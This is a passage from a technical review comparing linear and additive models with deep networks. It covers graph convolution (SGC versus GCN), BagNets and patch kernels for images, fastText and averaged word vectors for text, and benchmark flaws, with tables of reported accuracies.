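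Whether averaging helps depends on how neighbours' classes relate to the node's own. Suppose a feature is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A node's own feature then has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Averaging it with the features of four neighbours reduces the noise to 0.45. If all four neighbours are in the same class as the node, the signal is still 1 and the ratio rises to 2.2. If only two are, the signal falls to 0.2 and the ratio to 0.45, which is worse than ignoring the graph. If none are, the signal is −0.6 and the ratio is 1.3, since a linear classifier can handle the change of sign with a negative weight. Averaging therefore works worst when neighbours' classes are unrelated to the node's own, and better when they always differ.

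*Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024) gives accuracies for ten graphs:

| Graph | Homophily | MLP (no graph) | SGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.83 | 86.7% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 87.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| WikiCS | 0.65 | 73.5% | 77.6% | 78.6% |
| Blog | 0.40 | 93.1% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.38 | 42.3% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| Flickr | 0.24 | 89.4% | 59.0% | 69.1% |
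| Chameleon (filtered) | 0.24 | 35.0% | 42.4% | 41.5% |
| Actor | 0.22 | 34.7% | 29.5% | 30.8% |
| Squirrel (filtered) | 0.21 | 34.0% | 39.8% | 37.1% |
| Roman-Empire | 0.05 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 36.2% |

On Flickr and Blog, SGC scores 20 to 30 points lower than a network that doesn't use the graph. But SGC beats both alternatives on Chameleon and Squirrel, so homophily alone doesn't predict the outcome. SGC and GCN also match less closely than on the citation graphs, differing by more than two points on six of the ten graphs. GCN is ahead on four of those six.

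These failures come from the fixed smoothing as well as from linearity. *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks* (Pasa, Navarin and colleagues, 2021) replaces S^K with a learned weighted sum of powers of the graph matrix. The model is still linear in the node features, and SGC is essentially the special case in which only the last power has a nonzero weight. A learned filter can keep high frequencies. On the three-node path, for example, the filter I − S multiplies each pattern by its λ, which removes the smooth pattern and slightly strengthens the alternating one.

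### Retuned networks

Matching a GCN's accuracy means less if the GCN was poorly tuned. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) retuned three older graph networks, including GCN and GAT, and they took first place on 17 of 18 node-classification datasets, ahead of newer, more elaborate designs. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz, 2026) reports 84.4% accuracy on Cora for a similarly tuned GCN. SGC's 2019 result of 81.0% is 3.4 points lower, but SGC did not get the same tuning in that comparison.

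Roman-Empire is an extreme case, with published accuracies for "GCN" that include 36.2%, 44.4%, 73.7% and 91.1%. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap between 44.4% and 73.7%. An earlier benchmark paper had reported 73.7% for a GCN with several additions, including a two-layer MLP after every averaging step. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues removed the additions, the score fell to 44.4%. SGC's 42.9% is close to the score of this plain GCN and far below the two higher scores. The extra nonlinear layers may account for much of the difference, but other parts changed at the same time. The GCN that reached 91.1% also had residual connections, which carry a node's own features past the averaging step. These connections are linear, so some of the improvement may not come from nonlinearity.

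Simple methods have also become stronger. *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020) introduced Correct and Smooth, which starts with a simple classifier trained without any learning over the graph. The method then spreads the classifier's errors on labelled nodes along the edges to correct nearby predictions, and smooths the corrected predictions. It uses homophily directly by assuming that neighbours have similar errors and similar labels.

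### The argument over benchmarks

If a linear model matches a network on a benchmark, the benchmark may be unable to give a better model a higher score. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that poor benchmarks are a general problem in graph learning, and that models hardly need the graphs in some popular datasets. They trained three networks on three sets of molecules, once with the real chemical bonds and once with a fixed, regular graph unrelated to the molecule. The networks did as well or better with the unrelated graph in five of the nine comparisons.

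The evidence is noisy, since each result averages only three runs and several standard deviations exceed four points of AUC. On the largest of the three datasets, networks using the real bonds scored between 67 and 70, against 64 for a model with no graph. But using the irrelevant graph also gave about 68 there, so even that gain may not come from the chemical structure.

Poor tuning can make a graph look more useful than it is. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a tuned MLP that ignored the graph performed about as well as most graph networks on four datasets of Amazon products and scientific co-authors, but the graph networks' scores came from earlier work. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz tuned both kinds of model, and on Amazon-Computer the best graph network scored 93.9% and the MLP 87.8%.

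In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the analyzed papers, at least one reported score was significantly lower than a score another paper had already published for the same method. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, a small heterophilous graph, the best known MLP beat every non-MLP method. This comparison somewhat favors the MLP, because its score is the best from the whole literature, while the other scores come from a single paper. Some of the scores may also come from different test procedures. Even so, Cornell is a poor benchmark for showing progress in using graphs, and it remains in use. Of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of benchmarks, 42.4% used the group of older heterophilous datasets that includes Cornell. Two graphs from the same period,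 Chameleon and Squirrel, originally contained duplicated nodes, so a model could score well by recognizing copies.

### Linear models on newer benchmarks

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz tested whether graph networks need to learn how to combine neighbours' features. For each node, they computed the mean, sum, maximum and minimum of every feature over its neighbours, repeated this for nodes further away, and put the results in one row. They then trained an MLP on these rows, using validation data to choose the best set of summaries. By their count, the MLP rivalled or beat the tuned graph networks on 12 of 14 datasets, including Cora and Citeseer, where it was behind by 1.5 and 2.2 points.

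They also replaced the MLP with a single linear layer. The table compares the two classifiers on the full set of four summaries. Scores are accuracies, except for Minesweeper, where they are AUC × 100.

| Dataset | MLP, no graph | Linear layer, fixed summaries | MLP, fixed summaries | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | 93.6 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Amazon-Computer | 87.8 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
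| Coauthor-Physics | 96.0 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Cora | 58.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Citeseer | 57.2 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Pubmed | 68.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 49.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| Minesweeper | 51.7 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 97.7 |

The linear layer comes within two points of the best network only on the first three datasets, which are among the older ones. It is about eight points behind on Minesweeper and Amazon-Ratings, which belong to a newer collection meant to replace the flawed heterophilous graphs. Even this model is linear only in its summaries, not in the original features, because the summaries include maxima and minima. On Penn94, a newer Facebook friendship graph, SGC reaches 76.1% and GCN reaches 82.5%, according to results that Ritzert reproduces.

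Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, isolated the effect of nonlinearity in the smoothing itself. They compared fixed linear smoothing with fixed smoothing that applied a nonlinear function at every step, and trained an MLP on the result in both cases. Smoothing with a scaled tanh, a function that flattens large values, beat linear smoothing on all nine datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.1 points on Squirrel to 9.0 on Wisconsin, and was 0.7 on Cora. The comparison slightly favors the nonlinear version, because the MLP received each node's values from both before and after the nonlinear function, and these are the same with linear smoothing. On three much larger graphs that change over time, linear and nonlinear smoothing had similar accuracy.

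RelBench, a benchmark, turns business and scientific databases into graphs by linking related rows. Nguyen, Dwivedi and Gust (2026), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for Relational Deep Learning*, applied SGC's smoothing to these graphs and trained an MLP on the output. On the eight classification tasks in the first version of RelBench, the average AUC was 0.560 with a row's own features, 0.737 with smoothing, and 0.754 with a trained graph network. Smoothing therefore accounted for 91% of the graph network's gain over a row's own features, and the share was the same on four tasks from the second version. Correct and Smooth raised the average by only 0.005 on the first set of tasks and 0.0002 on the second. The graph network was well ahead on some tasks. In predicting which users would leave a beer-rating site, it scored 0.943 and the smoothed MLP scored 0.897.

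These results support fixed smoothing on newer benchmarks more than they support linear models, because the classifier that follows the smoothing is nonlinear.

### Does propagation do most of the work?

Wu and colleagues concluded that the "expressive power" of GCNs probably comes mainly from repeated averaging, or propagation, rather than nonlinear feature extraction. If expressive power means the range of functions a model can represent, this conclusion is too strong. In a graph with no edges other than self-loops, averaging changes nothing, so GCN becomes an ordinary deep network and SGC becomes ordinary logistic regression. Only the deep network can compute XOR. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites a theoretical result that nonlinearity does not make GCNs more expressive. But the model it analyzes has a ReLU network after the linear averaging,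 so that model could also compute XOR.

The conclusion holds up well for accuracy on homophilous graphs. On Cora, the best graph network in Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz's comparison is 25.8 points ahead of an MLP without the graph, and a linear layer on fixed summaries recovers 22.5 of those points. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that classic graph networks beat MLPs without a graph by about 12 to 30 F1 points across seven datasets, and beat logistic regression by more. This is compatible with the conclusion because it shows that the graph was valuable, but not whether the ReLUs were. Testing the ReLUs would require a comparison with SGC or a similar model. On Flickr and Blog, by contrast, propagation makes the predictions worse, so it cannot explain any success a network has there.

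### Is SGC "naturally interpretable"?

Wu and colleagues also describe SGC as "naturally interpretable". They infer this from its form, and their experiments measure predictive performance and training time, not interpretability. The form does have an advantage, because every score is an exact sum of contributions from individual features of individual nodes. Suppose that in the three-node path only paper A contains the word "neural", which has a weight of 2 for some subject. After two rounds of smoothing, the word adds 0.83 to A's score for that subject, 0.68 to B's and 0.33 to C's. A GCN's scores do not split up so neatly, since the effect of one word can depend on which ReLUs the other words have activated.

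The weights are harder to interpret. Cora has 1,433 features and only 140 labelled papers, so infinitely many weight tables give the same scores to all the labelled papers. Training picks one by penalizing large weights, so a large weight on a word need not mean that the word is characteristic of the subject. The weight also applies to the word's frequency across a neighbourhood of papers, not in the paper being classified. Explanations based on these weights apply only to SGC, not to the GCN it matches.

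Meaningful features may help interpretability more than linearity does. In the Minesweeper dataset, each node is a square on the board, and the task is to predict which squares hide bombs. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz trained an MLP on neighbourhood averages and analysed it with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its input features. The most important feature was the share of neighbouring squares with a bomb count of zero. A square with any such neighbour cannot contain a bomb, so we can tell from the rules of the game that the feature is informative, even though the classifier is nonlinear.

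## Image and text models that add up evidence from small parts

SGC's score for a node is a sum of contributions from the features of nearby nodes. Several well-known image and text classifiers do something similar within a single input. They divide it into small parts, score each part separately for every class, and add up the scores. For an input with parts p₁ to pₙ, the score for class c is

z_c = s_c(p₁) + s_c(p₂) + … + s_c(pₙ) + b_c

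where s_c is a function that scores one part and b_c is a constant. The model chooses the class with the highest total. Some versions divide the sum by n, which turns it into an average.

In a bag-of-words classifier, the parts are words, and s_c returns a word's weight for class c. This classifier is the same as logistic regression on word counts, since a word that occurs three times adds its weight three times. In a BagNet, an image classifier, the parts are small square patches, and s_c is a deep network.

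All these models have two limitations. Rearranging the parts leaves every score unchanged, and changing one part always has the same effect on the total, whatever the other parts are. The second limitation rules out even some tasks in which arrangement doesn't matter. One example is saying whether two squares, far apart in an image and each red or blue, differ in colour. This is XOR with patches in place of binary inputs, so no sum of patch scores can solve it.

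### Linear models on raw pixels

A linear model on raw pixels also adds up small contributions, but it has a separate weight for every pixel position, so its score depends rigidly on how the pixels are arranged. If an object moves a few pixels to the left, the model multiplies its pixels by different weights, and the score can change completely.

A linear classifier on raw pixels can work tolerably well when the objects are simple and always in the same place. MNIST consists of small, centred images of handwritten digits, and *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) reports about 90% accuracy for logistic regression on its pixels. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but its images are colour photographs of things like cats and trucks, taken from many angles. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports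 about 40% accuracy (59.7% error) for a linear classifier on its raw pixels.

Adding nonlinearity alone did not help much. In the same experiment, a three-layer ReLU network on the same pixels reached only 49% accuracy. Neither model had information about which pixels were next to each other, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have affected the results. *Least Squares Revisited* (2013) got over 85% on CIFAR-10 with linear regression, using features computed by sliding small filters across each image. On this task, giving a linear model good features improved accuracy far more than adding hidden layers without those features.

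ImageNet is harder still, with 1.2 million training photographs and 1,000 classes. Researchers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every position in the image. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists a top-5 accuracy of only 26% for a CNN with one hidden layer. A linear model on raw pixels lacks these filters, so it would presumably do worse.

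Deleting the nonlinearities from a deep CNN also lowers its accuracy considerably, unlike in the graph networks. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016), replacing a CNN's ReLUs with linear functions lowered its accuracy on reduced-size images from 47.1% to 38.9%. The modified network was probably still nonlinear, because the standard design included max pooling, a nonlinear step that keeps only the largest value in each small region.

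### How a BagNet classifies an image

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network could do if it only ever combined evidence from small patches by addition. They modified ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter uses a single position, so it cannot bring in information from neighbouring positions. The resulting BagNet works in four steps:

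1. Take overlapping patches of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels from an image of 224×224 pixels.
2. Pass each patch through the network, which turns it into 2,048 numbers.
3. Apply a linear classifier to those numbers, which gives the patch a score for each of the 1,000 classes.
4. Average the scores over all patches, and apply a softmax to get probabilities.

The classifier in step 3 and the averaging in step 4 are both linear, so averaging the 2,048 numbers first and then classifying the average would give the same result.

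The table shows accuracy by patch size. The top-1 figures, which count only the model's top prediction, come from later tests by Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The last column gives the correlation between the BagNet's class scores and those of VGG-16, an older standard CNN.

| Patch size | Share of image area | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
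|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 0.2% | 41.4% | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| 17×17 | 0.6% | 55.1% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33×33 | 2.2% | 61.3% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet matches the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the usual approach to image recognition after 2012. With 33-pixel patches, it comes within three percentage points of VGG-16's 90.1%. Before deep learning, the best bag-of-features models used hand-designed descriptions of patches and reached about 75%.

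A BagNet is simple only in how it combines patches. Its patch scorer is a deep network, with many nonlinear layers trained on all of ImageNet. A BagNet can compute the XOR of two binary inputs only if both fit in one patch. The result therefore shows that ImageNet requires little nonlinear interaction between distant parts of an image. It doesn't show the same for neighbouring pixels, so BagNets are not evidence that a linear model can recognize objects.

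The additive design makes a BagNet's decisions easier to trace, because every class score is an exact sum over patches. Brendel and Bethge used this to find the patches that contributed most to each class. The top patches for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up as a trophy. In one image, the green edges of sliced cucumber caused the model to label it "Granny Smith" instead of "cleaver". These explanations show where the evidence was, but not how the 50-layer scorer turned a patch of fingers into evidence for a fish.

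### Do standard networks ignore arrangement too?

Brendel and Bethge argued that ordinary deep networks follow a similar strategy, at least in part. They compared the networks' behaviour in several ways, because similar accuracy alone could not show a shared strategy.

One test used images scrambled by an algorithm that destroys the overall layout but preserves statistics of local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images very hard to recognize. The test is rather favourable to VGG-16, because the algorithm works by matching statistics of a CNN's hidden activations. The algorithm also doesn't work for newer designs such as ResNet, so the test provides little evidence about them.

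Another test measured whether distant parts of an image interact, which additive models don't allow. The researchers covered a set of well-separated patches one at a time and added up the changes in the class score. Then they covered all the patches at once and measured the change. In a BagNet, the two results must be equal if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they were closely correlated for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, so distant parts of the image interacted little. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

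They also tested whether the networks rely on the same parts of an image as BagNets. They covered 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, choosing them with either BagNet heatmaps or heatmaps from attribution methods. BagNet heatmaps show the score of each patch, while attribution methods examine a network directly to estimate how much each pixel mattered to it. The better a heatmap identifies the parts the network relies on, the more covering them should lower the probability the network gives to its original answer.

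| Network tested | Best attribution method | BagNet, 17-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

The BagNet heatmaps did better on all four networks, even though they came from a different model. Anyone proposing a new attribution method could use them as a simple baseline. But two networks can rely on the same region and still combine its contents differently. For example, a network that recognized the complete outline of a dog would also do worse if someone covered the dog's eyes.

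The comparison of errors is weaker evidence. BagNet-33 and the standard networks tended to make more errors on the same classes, agreeing about as closely as VGG-11 and VGG-16 did with each other. But this agreement is between averages for whole classes, so it does not show that the models misclassified the same images, which is what error consistency measures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, scrambled images more directly by cutting them into square tiles and shuffling the tiles. They used 800 images from 16 broad categories and also tested 20 people. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

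| | 3×3 tiles | 6×6 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP (a Transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% |

The drop to 28% is weak evidence that ResNet-50 uses arrangement, because a BagNet might also do badly on a 6×6 grid. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches fit inside one tile, and the rest would contain pieces of two or more. The 3×3 result is more informative because it shows that the basic ResNet-50 can usually still name an object when the overall layout is lost. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They reject the popular view that the networks rely mainly on texture, because ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after fine texture was smoothed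 away.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, yet one keeps 28% of its accuracy and the other 62%. Researchers who make claims about how ResNet-50 recognizes objects therefore need to say how the network was trained. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because modern training often includes altered images, some of which resemble images with shuffled tiles.

### Patches without a trained network

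Thiry and colleagues removed the deep patch scorer as well. Their method has no trained layers before the final classifier:

1. Pick a few thousand patches at random from the training images to form a dictionary, and rescale them so that common patterns, such as overall brightness, don't dominate comparisons.
2. For every patch in a new image, record which dictionary patches are most similar to it, as a list of 1s and 0s. On CIFAR-10, the closest 40% get a 1.
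3. Add up these lists within each region of the image.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the totals.

This is a kernel method, meaning it compares images using a fixed measure of similarity. With 60,000 dictionary patches of 6×6 pixels, it scored 86.7% on CIFAR-10, and a smoother version of step 2 raised this to 86.9%, compared with 89.1% for AlexNet. A linear classifier on raw pixels gets about 40%, so the method achieves almost all of AlexNet's improvement over that classifier without training any hidden layer.

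The dictionary has to come from real images. Replacing the patches with random noise lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. The patches can come from a different dataset, since taking them from ImageNet lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a smaller version with 2,048 patches, training the dictionary as part of the network made almost no difference.

On ImageNet, the patch method reached 36.0% top-1 and 57.6% top-5 accuracy. This was a record for methods without learned features, but BagNet-9 gets 70.0% top-5 from patches that cover a smaller share of the image. The gap is only a rough measure of what a deep, trained patch scorer contributes, because the patch method also used smaller images and a dictionary of just 2,048 patches. The patch method did have one advantage over a BagNet, because it keeps separate totals for different regions and so retains some of the image's layout, which a pure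 bag of features discards.

### Word counts and fastText

For text, the additive model is much older and the part scorer can be a plain table of weights. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, introduced a fast version called fastText. It gives each word a short list of learned numbers (a vector), averages the vectors of all the words in a text, and applies a linear classifier and a softmax. With x for the word frequencies, A for the table of word vectors and B for the classifier's weights, it computes

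softmax(B A x)

fastText has no nonlinearity between its word-vector matrix A and its classifier matrix B, so the product BA is a single table with one weight per word and class. In the main experiments, the word vectors had ten numbers each, which restricts the table only when there are more than ten classes. With ten or fewer, fastText can represent any linear classifier on the same word frequencies.

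fastText can also treat pairs of neighbouring words, or bigrams, as additional parts. The model is still a sum, but "not good" now has its own weight, separate from those of "not" and "good".

The table compares accuracies on seven large datasets. The results for word counts and for the deep CNN, which had up to 29 layers, come from earlier papers that Joulin and colleagues cite. The results for averaged word vectors come from *Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018).

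| Dataset | Task | Word counts | fastText, words only | fastText with bigrams | Averaged word vectors | Deep CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic | 88.8% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Yahoo Answers | Topic | 68.9% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| DBpedia | Type of entity | 96.6% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Yelp, 2 classes | Sentiment | 92.2% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 95.7% |
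| Yelp, 5 classes | Sentiment | 58.0% | 60.4% | 63.9% | 60.7% | 64.7% |
| Amazon, 2 classes | Sentiment | 90.4% | 91.2% | 94.6% | – | 95.7% |
| Amazon, 5 classes | Sentiment | 54.6% | 55.8% | 60.2% | – | 63.0% |

On the first three datasets, fastText with single words is at most 1.4 points behind the deep CNN, and on AG News it is slightly ahead. On the four review datasets, it is 1.9 to 7.2 points behind. Adding bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) reduces the largest gap to 2.8 points and closes the smallest. Bigrams therefore capture most of what the deep CNN gained from word order in reviews.

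The word-count and fastText columns also differ by up to 3.1 points, although without bigrams both models are linear in the words. The difference must come from details such as the vocabulary and fitting method.

fastText was also far cheaper. One pass through the two-class Amazon data took it 10 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the 29-layer CNN needed seven hours on a graphics card. Joulin and colleagues questioned whether simple tasks like sentiment analysis were the right ones for evaluating deep networks.

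### Two sentences with the same word counts

A bag-of-words model cannot distinguish these two reviews:

- The food was good, not bad.
- The food was bad, not good.

Both reviews contain the same six words once each. With weights of 2 for "good", −2.5 for "bad", −0.5 for "not" and 0 for the other words, each review scores −1, which gives it a 0.27 probability of being positive. The model therefore classifies both as negative and is wrong about the first. Other weights could make both positive, but any bag-of-words model gives the two reviews the same label, so it gets exactly one right.

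Bigrams solve this case, because only the first review contains "not bad" and only the second contains "not good". They fail on a slightly longer pair:

- The acting was good but the plot was bad.
- The plot was good but the acting was bad.

"The acting was good and the plot was bad" and "The plot was good and the acting was bad" contain the same words and the same eight bigrams, including "was good", "was bad", "acting was" and "plot was". A model that adds up evidence from words and bigrams must therefore give the same output for both sentences, even if it is trained to predict whether the plot was good. Adding three-word parts such as "plot was good" would fix this, but longer sentences could cause the same problem again.

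### Averaged word vectors

Shen and colleagues started from word vectors pretrained on a very large collection of text. Their simplest model averages the vectors of a text's words and classifies the average. If the classifier is linear, this too is a sum of word scores, because the weights can be applied to each word's vector before averaging. Pretraining gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, so a classifier that has learned from "excellent" can give a sensible score to "superb" even if "superb" was rare in its own training data.

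The main results used a classifier with a hidden layer, so the models were not strictly linear. Replacing that classifier with a linear one made little difference. For a version that combined the average of each vector component with its maximum, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 73.2% on Yahoo Answers and from 93.8% to 93.7% on two-class Yelp. With the hidden layer, this version was slightly more accurate than the 29-layer CNN on both topic datasets.

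They also tested how much an LSTM gains from word order. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time, so it can use the order. They trained one LSTM on normal texts and another on texts with shuffled words, then tested both on normal texts.

| Dataset | Task | Trained on normal texts | Trained on shuffled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Topic | 72.8% | 72.9% |
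| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Yelp, 2 classes | Sentiment | 95.1% | 93.5% |

Shuffling the words made almost no difference on the first two tasks. On Yelp it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points to 93.5%, almost the same as the 93.6% for averaged word vectors. The shuffling test is better evidence than a match in scores because it shows that word order accounts for roughly all of the LSTM's lead on Yelp. It also shows that a network able to use word order may gain nothing from it. Someone who found a circuit for tracking word order in the Yahoo LSTM could not use the LSTM's accuracy as evidence that the circuit mattered.

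Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, criticized the comparison. Shen and colleagues had not given the LSTMs the same preprocessing and range of settings as their own models, and had taken many of the network scores from earlier papers. These problems weaken any claim that averaged vectors beat an LSTM. They matter less for the shuffling experiment, which compared two LSTMs.

### Untrained sentence encoders

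Wieting and Kiela took the same idea further by asking what training a sentence encoder adds. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence's word vectors into one long vector for the whole sentence, which other researchers can then use for many tasks. They compared two trained encoders with three whose weights were random:

- a random projection, which multiplies each word vector by a table of random numbers and pools the results, for example by taking the maximum of each component
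- an LSTM with random weights
- an echo state network, a simpler recurrent network with random weights, set up so that the influence of earlier words gradually fades

In every case, the only part trained on the task was a logistic regression on the sentence vector. The ten tasks included sentiment, question type and similarity of meaning.

InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of hand-labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, was 0.4 points behind, though it used older word vectors, which put it at a disadvantage. These averages mix accuracies with correlations, and using the best of the three random encoders on each task slightly inflates the random score. Still, InferSent scored 4.7 points higher overall than a plain average of word vectors, and random encoders achieved 3.0 points of that gain.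 As in Thiry and colleagues' experiments, much of the benefit came from expanding good features at random, not from training the expansion.

The random encoders are not all bags of words, since two of them are recurrent. Wieting and Kiela tested what the sentence vectors contained by training classifiers to detect specific properties. One task was to say whether someone had swapped two adjacent words, where guessing gets 50%:

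| Encoder | Trained? | Detecting swapped words | Identifying a word in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | No | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Random projection | No | 49.8% | 97.1% |
| Random LSTM | No | 55.2% | 94.1% |
| Echo state network | No | 62.9% | 92.4% |
| InferSent | Yes | 57.3% | 93.5% |
| SkipThought | Yes | 69.4% | 79.9% |

The first two ignore order and do no better than guessing. The echo state network, an untrained random recurrent network, beats InferSent, so InferSent's score alone doesn't show that training on sentence pairs taught it something about word order. SkipThought's lead over all the random encoders is better evidence that training helped, though its vectors were also somewhat longer.

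### Health misinformation in 2026

Recent work shows the same pattern. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (Sikosana, 2026) compared linear classifiers with five small neural networks on two sets of English texts about COVID-19. The networks were CNNs, LSTMs and combinations of them, and an ensemble averaged their predicted probabilities. The linear models used TF-IDF weights for single words, bigrams, and sequences of three to five characters. The measure was macro-F1, which scores each class by balancing missed cases against false alarms, then averages the two scores.

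| Dataset | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine | Best single network | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID19-FNIR | 0.9966 | 0.9966 | 0.9957 | 0.9963 |
| CONSTRAINT | 0.9518 | 0.9574 | 0.9169 | 0.9272 |

On COVID19-FNIR, the linear models' accuracy lead of 0.0003 is negligible. Across three random splits with 1,088 test texts each, each linear model made about 11 errors in 3,264 predictions, and the ensemble made about 12. With so few errors left to correct, no model could have shown a meaningful advantage.

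The dataset may also be easy because its true items came from verified news publishers and its false ones from material that fact-checkers had collected. A model could do well by recognizing a source's style, without being able to judge whether a health claim is true. Sikosana likewise concludes that the scores reflect a predictable benchmark rather than a general understanding of misinformation.

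Sikosana removed exact duplicates so that no test text also appeared in the training set. This is a useful precaution, given how duplicates affected the gzip comparison, but it leaves paraphrases and repeated claims in place. If twenty posts repeat one rumour in slightly different words, some will probably end up in the training set and others in the test set.

On CONSTRAINT, a set of social-media posts, the linear support vector machine was three points ahead of the ensemble. The comparison favored the linear models, whose final versions trained on the training and validation sets together, a third more data than the 6,417 texts the networks had. The networks made only two passes through the data, with word vectors that started from random values and without separate tuning for each design. The result shows that these small networks were not worth their extra complexity, but a better-trained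 network might have closed the gap.

Sikosana also excluded pretrained language models such as BERT, to compare what each model could learn from the task's own data. The study therefore does not test whether a linear model matches a current language model at detecting health misinformation.

### Comparison with current models

On ImageNet, additive models are now much less accurate than models such as DINOv2, a Transformer that learned its features from unlabelled images. In tests by Doshi and colleagues, DINOv2 reached 84.1% top-1 accuracy and BagNet-33 reached 61.3%. The patch method's best score is 36.0%.

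In text classification, the gap between linear models and deep networks depends on the task. Averaged over the seven datasets in the gzip comparison, a linear classifier on word weights was within half a point of BERT. But sorting texts into a fixed list of categories is only a small part of what current language models do. A sum of word scores cannot write an answer, translate a sentence or follow an instruction, and it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

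Doshi and colleagues designed an image task with the same property. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal or object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different one, such as an elephant, in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both images correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs. A model that added up scores for the 16 tiles would always fail, because it would have to give the same answer to both images.

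| Model | Pairs with both images correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (a Transformer trained on labelled images) | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP and EVA-CLIP (Transformers trained on images with captions) | 77.8% |

BagNets can score above zero because some of their patches cross the borders between tiles, and the contents of those patches change when the tiles are rearranged. Judging by the scores, this helps very little. ResNet-50's low score fits Brendel and Bethge's view that older networks make limited use of arrangement. That view does not extend to the best current models, which approach human performance on the task.

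Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely on the rearranged tiles. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels has a top-1 accuracy of 76.4% on ImageNet and gets 23.6% of the rearranged pairs right. A SigLIP model of the same size has an ImageNet accuracy of 75.0% but gets 77.8% of the pairs right.

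## How often simple models match deep ones

Researchers published many of the graph, image and text results because they were surprising, so those results can't show how often simple models match deep ones. To estimate this, researchers need a set of tasks chosen before anyone knows how well simple models do on them. The broadest such set is the 36 tasks that Ellington and colleagues drew from scientific journals.

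### The 36 tasks and their baselines

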